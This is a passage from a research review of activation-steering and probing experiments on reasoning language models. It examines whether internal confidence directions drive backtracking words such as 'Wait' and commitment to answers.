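Cheng and colleagues came closest to running the full test. They studied Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and the 32B distilled Qwen model on five datasets, three of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects. In each trace they looked at answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They used a language model to find these sentences, and on average about 89% of its selections agreed with their own annotations.

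To measure stated confidence, they added the text "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each proposal and computed the expected digit from the model's predictions. To find a confidence direction, they took activations at the last token of the added text and subtracted the mean for 100 proposals with below-median confidence from the mean for 100 with above-median confidence. They computed a second direction, for commitment, by subtracting the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at the final proposals of traces.

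They then steered a single token and measured both the stated confidence and the probability that the next word after a proposal would be "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" or "Another". Without steering, one of these words follows 52% to 62% of earlier proposals but fewer than 2% of final ones. The table gives the difference between the effects of negative and positive steering, measured on 500 test proposals.

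| | Backtracking words: confidence direction | Backtracking words: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.717 | 1.080 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.286 | 1.222 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.089 | 0.563 |

The asymmetry mentioned earlier for Olmo appears in all three models. The commitment direction has only 9% to 29% of the confidence direction's effect on stated confidence. But the confidence direction affects backtracking words about as much as the commitment direction does, even though it was fitted to a different outcome at a different token.

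The scale partly hides this difference because many proposals already have a stated confidence close to 9, so positive steering can't raise it much, whichever direction is used. Negative steering has more room, and there the commitment direction has only 6% to 19% of the confidence direction's effect.

The researchers computed each direction separately from each of the five datasets, and the table reports only the one that performed best on the test proposals. In Olmo, the confidence direction from graduate-level science questions had a gap of only 0.24 for backtracking words, compared with 0.585 for the one from competition mathematics. Choosing the best of five inflates the results for both directions, so it probably doesn't explain the asymmetry, but the researchers would have reported a much weaker connection if they had used only the science questions.

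### Two alternative explanations

The confidence direction might affect backtracking words simply because the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it was to write "Wait" after the proposal. Cheng and colleagues tested this in an appendix with a third direction, which separates proposals where a backtracking word was likely from those where it was unlikely. This direction had the largest effect of the three on backtracking words, with gaps of 0.79, 0.95 and 0.95 in the three models, but its effect on stated confidence was only 9% to 18% of the confidence direction's.

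This third direction is probably more useful than the commitment direction for the question of separateness. Final proposals differ from earlier ones in many ways, including how much text precedes them, whereas the third direction was fitted to the same outcome that it steers. With it, the experiment has a small version of the table described earlier, with each effect given as a share of the effect of the direction fitted to that outcome:

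| Direction | Effect on backtracking words | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to backtracking words | 100% | 9–18% |
| Fitted to stated confidence | 68–79% | 100% |

This most resembles the third invented outcome, in which doubt leads to backtracking.

The other possible explanation is that the confidence direction represents progress through the trace, since stated confidence tends to rise during a trace and high-confidence proposals therefore come later on average. The researchers divided proposals into four groups (the first in a trace, the final one, and the earlier and later halves of those between) and took equal numbers of high- and low-confidence proposals from each group. This removed 83% of the difference in average position. The direction computed from this balanced sample kept about 89% of the original's effect on backtracking words. Because the high- and low-confidence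 sets contained equal numbers of final proposals, the direction can't simply be the difference between final proposals and the rest.

The control worked less well for one of the six effects. In Qwen 3 32B, the gap in stated confidence fell from 4.29 to 2.73 after matching, so position may account for part of what that model's original direction captured.

### What the asymmetry implies

A plausible explanation is that confidence is one of several inputs to the decision to reconsider. If the model estimates how sure it is and then uses that estimate to choose its next word, changing the estimate would affect both its stated confidence and the next word. A change made later in the computation, closer to where the word is chosen, would mostly affect the word.

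Other results fit this explanation. The confidence direction's effect on backtracking words peaks in the middle layers, at about the depth where it begins to change stated confidence. The commitment direction's effect rises in the middle layers and lasts through the final ones. The researchers also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, directly to each direction. In Olmo, one end of the confidence direction gave high scores to words such as "flawless", and the other to words such as "questionable". One end of the commitment direction gave high scores to "However" and "But", and the other to the start of the tag that closes the reasoning trace.

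But this last result also suggests that the commitment direction may mainly raise and lower the scores of particular words. If so, there is no reason to expect it to change which digit the model writes after a question about confidence. The asymmetry would then reflect how the researchers found the direction, and another direction, fitted to changes of approach worded in various ways, might affect stated confidence much more.

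The results count against a single shared mechanism for backtracking and uncertainty. Researchers can change the probability of a backtracking word across most of its range while changing stated confidence by about one point or less. High confidence may be enough to make a model stop, but it evidently isn't necessary. Cheng and colleagues found traces that ended with the model giving an answer it wasn't confident in because it had already spent so long on the problem.

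### Right angles without independence

The steering results show that the model does not represent confidence and commitment independently, even though their directions are nearly orthogonal. Near the layer where the confidence direction works best, its cosine with the commitment direction averages 0.028 and never exceeds 0.122.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional activation space, that the confidence direction is (1, 0) and the commitment direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Suppose also that the gradient is (−1, −1) for backtracking words and (1, 0.2) for stated confidence. Adding one unit of either direction then lowers backtracking by 1. Adding one unit of confidence raises stated confidence by 1, while adding one unit of commitment raises it by only 0.2. Two directions at right angles can therefore produce the pattern in the experiments, including the asymmetry, because the cosine measures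 only the angle between them and not how later layers combine them.

The two directions also come from different kinds of token. The model is about to write a digit at the end of the confidence question, but a sentence at the end of a proposal. High and low confidence may therefore look different at the two positions, which would lower the cosine similarity between the directions even if both were related to the same estimate. Computing a confidence direction at the end of the proposal, with the same stated-confidence labels, would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of token.

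### Backtracking as "Wait", uncertainty as a number

These results may not fully apply to the behaviour categories, because two of the seven words used to measure backtracking, "Hmm" and "Maybe", often express doubt. If the confidence direction lowered the probability of only these two words, it would appear to affect backtracking when it had affected only the expression of uncertainty. Reporting the change for each word separately would show whether this happened, and would need no new model runs if the researchers saved the predictions.

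Even "Wait" and "But" mostly don't introduce a change of approach here. Since 84% to 89% of traces propose only one distinct answer, the model typically goes over the problem again after a backtracking word and reaches the same answer. It will sometimes have used a new method, but in many cases it must be re-checking the old one. More accurately, the main result is that confidence influences whether a model reconsiders an answer. Whether confidence also influences the choice between checking the old method and trying a new one remains open.

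However, written and internal confidence seem only loosely related. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a proposal in the middle of a reasoning trace with a confidently worded one, the probability of a backtracking word changed by +1 to −6 percentage points. Steering the last token of the original sentence towards higher confidence lowered that probability by 48 to 71 points.

The researchers also regenerated proposals while steering and found that lower confidence led to more hesitant sentences or to immediate reconsideration, but they give only examples of this. Counting hedges, re-checks and changes of approach in the regenerated passages would bring the experiment much closer to the full test.

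### Evidence from unsteered traces

Cheng and colleagues tested whether each direction tracks the model's behaviour without steering. They calculated how far each proposal's activation extends along each direction, and compared this with whether the model then committed to its answer and with the probability of a backtracking word. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Confidence direction and commitment | Confidence direction and backtracking words | Commitment direction and backtracking words |
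|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.49 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.00 | −0.46 | −0.65 |

In the first two models, the confidence direction ranks proposals by the probability of a backtracking word almost as well as the commitment direction does. If used as an uncertainty probe, it would therefore also respond to upcoming reconsideration. The paper doesn't report how well the commitment direction tracks stated confidence, so it is unclear whether that direction is also unselective when used as a probe.

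The distilled model is harder to interpret. Its projection has zero correlation with commitment but a correlation of −0.46 with backtracking words, even though those words almost never follow a final proposal. Both results could hold because many earlier proposals aren't followed by backtracking words either. The projection could separate the earlier proposals that lead to "Wait" from those that don't, with final proposals scoring somewhere between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues point out that the other two models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and they suggest testing whether this strengthens the link between confidence and commitment. The three models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

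In Olmo and Qwen 3, stated confidence correlated less strongly with commitment (0.33 and 0.26) than the direction did. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, stated confidence had almost no correlation with commitment (0.09 and −0.03), but the direction still had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. The direction may predict commitment better because averaging over 200 proposals removed much of the noise in individual statements, or because it also reflects something besides confidence. The researchers used the position-matched direction only for steering, so position could still explain part of these correlations.

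### Do changes of belief accompany turning points?

If backtracking reflects a change in the model's confidence, the two should occur at around the same time. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and in GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their probes combine activations from all the tokens so far and predict which of four options the model will eventually choose. The probability of the leading option serves as the model's confidence. (A linear probe on single activations reached only 32% accuracy on R1, against 88% for these probes.)

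Gemini 2.5 Flash marked three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. The researchers counted a response as highly confident if the probe started at 90% or above and never fell below that. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of knowledge questions, the number of turning points per reasoning step was:

| | Highly confident responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
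| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The table supports a weaker claim, since turning points are only about twice as frequent per step in the less confident responses. Together with the published overall rates (0.038 and 0.089), these rates imply that about 15% of R1's turning points and 10% of GPT-OSS's occurred in highly confident responses. The table also groups responses by confidence rather than by belief shift, so a response whose confidence stayed at 60% throughout would count as less confident even though the model's belief never changed.

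Difficulty could explain much of the pattern. On a hard question, a model may have low confidence and also make mistakes it needs to correct, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore looked at timing within responses. They defined a belief shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between consecutive steps, and checked whether turning points were more common in the ten steps after a shift.

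The results were mixed. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a belief shift as in other windows. R1 showed no such relationship on the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU-Redux and occurred in 35% of windows without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond the relationship reversed. The results also varied considerably with the length of the window and the size of shift required. Boppana and colleagues conclude that timing within a short window doesn't consistently capture the relationship between confidence and turning points.

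This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem. The probe measures belief in a final answer, and a model can doubt or abandon its method while still favouring the same option. The turning points also depend on wording, because the prompt for Gemini lists "Wait" and "Actually" as signs of backtracking and "Hmm" and "But wait" as signs of reconsideration. A closer comparison would measure confidence in the current step and label changes of approach without relying on these words.

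### Steering further than the model normally goes

Steering doesn't show how much a model normally relies on a direction, partly because the intervention can be large. In most of Cheng and colleagues' single-token experiments, the added vector had the same length as the average activation at that point in the model. Adding such a vector at right angles to an activation of that length turns the activation by 45 degrees. Natural differences between confident and unconfident proposals may be much smaller.

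If natural differences along the direction are a tenth as large as the added vector, and the effect is proportional to the vector's length, then a gap of 0.6 in the probability of a backtracking word would correspond to a natural difference of only about 0.06. Adding the vector would strongly affect backtracking, but the direction would explain little of what the model usually does.

Effects at low strength are therefore more informative. Cheng and colleagues also steered continuously from proposals partway through the reasoning trace, using a vector a tenth as long as the activation. Raising confidence at this strength shortened the rest of the response by 284 to 751 tokens on average, depending on the model. But they don't report how this strength compares with natural variation, and the effect can build up over thousands of steered tokens. Ward and colleagues' vector worked at moderate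 strengths but not at low ones. They suggest that it may be only one of several signals that together determine whether the model backtracks.

A more direct test would exchange part of the activation between two proposals from the same problem, one where the model backtracks and one where it commits. Researchers could replace the first activation's component along the confidence direction with the second's and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the average probability of a backtracking word were 0.60 at proposals where the model backtracks and 0.02 at those where it commits. If the exchange lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the direction would account for about a quarter of the difference. Repeating this with the uncertainty and backtracking vectors, and with random directions, would give a version of the steering table that uses only values within the range the model produces by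 itself.

A related test is to remove a direction altogether, for example by setting its component to the average value, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If a model normally relies on several signals that carry much the same information, backtracking may continue after any one of them is removed.
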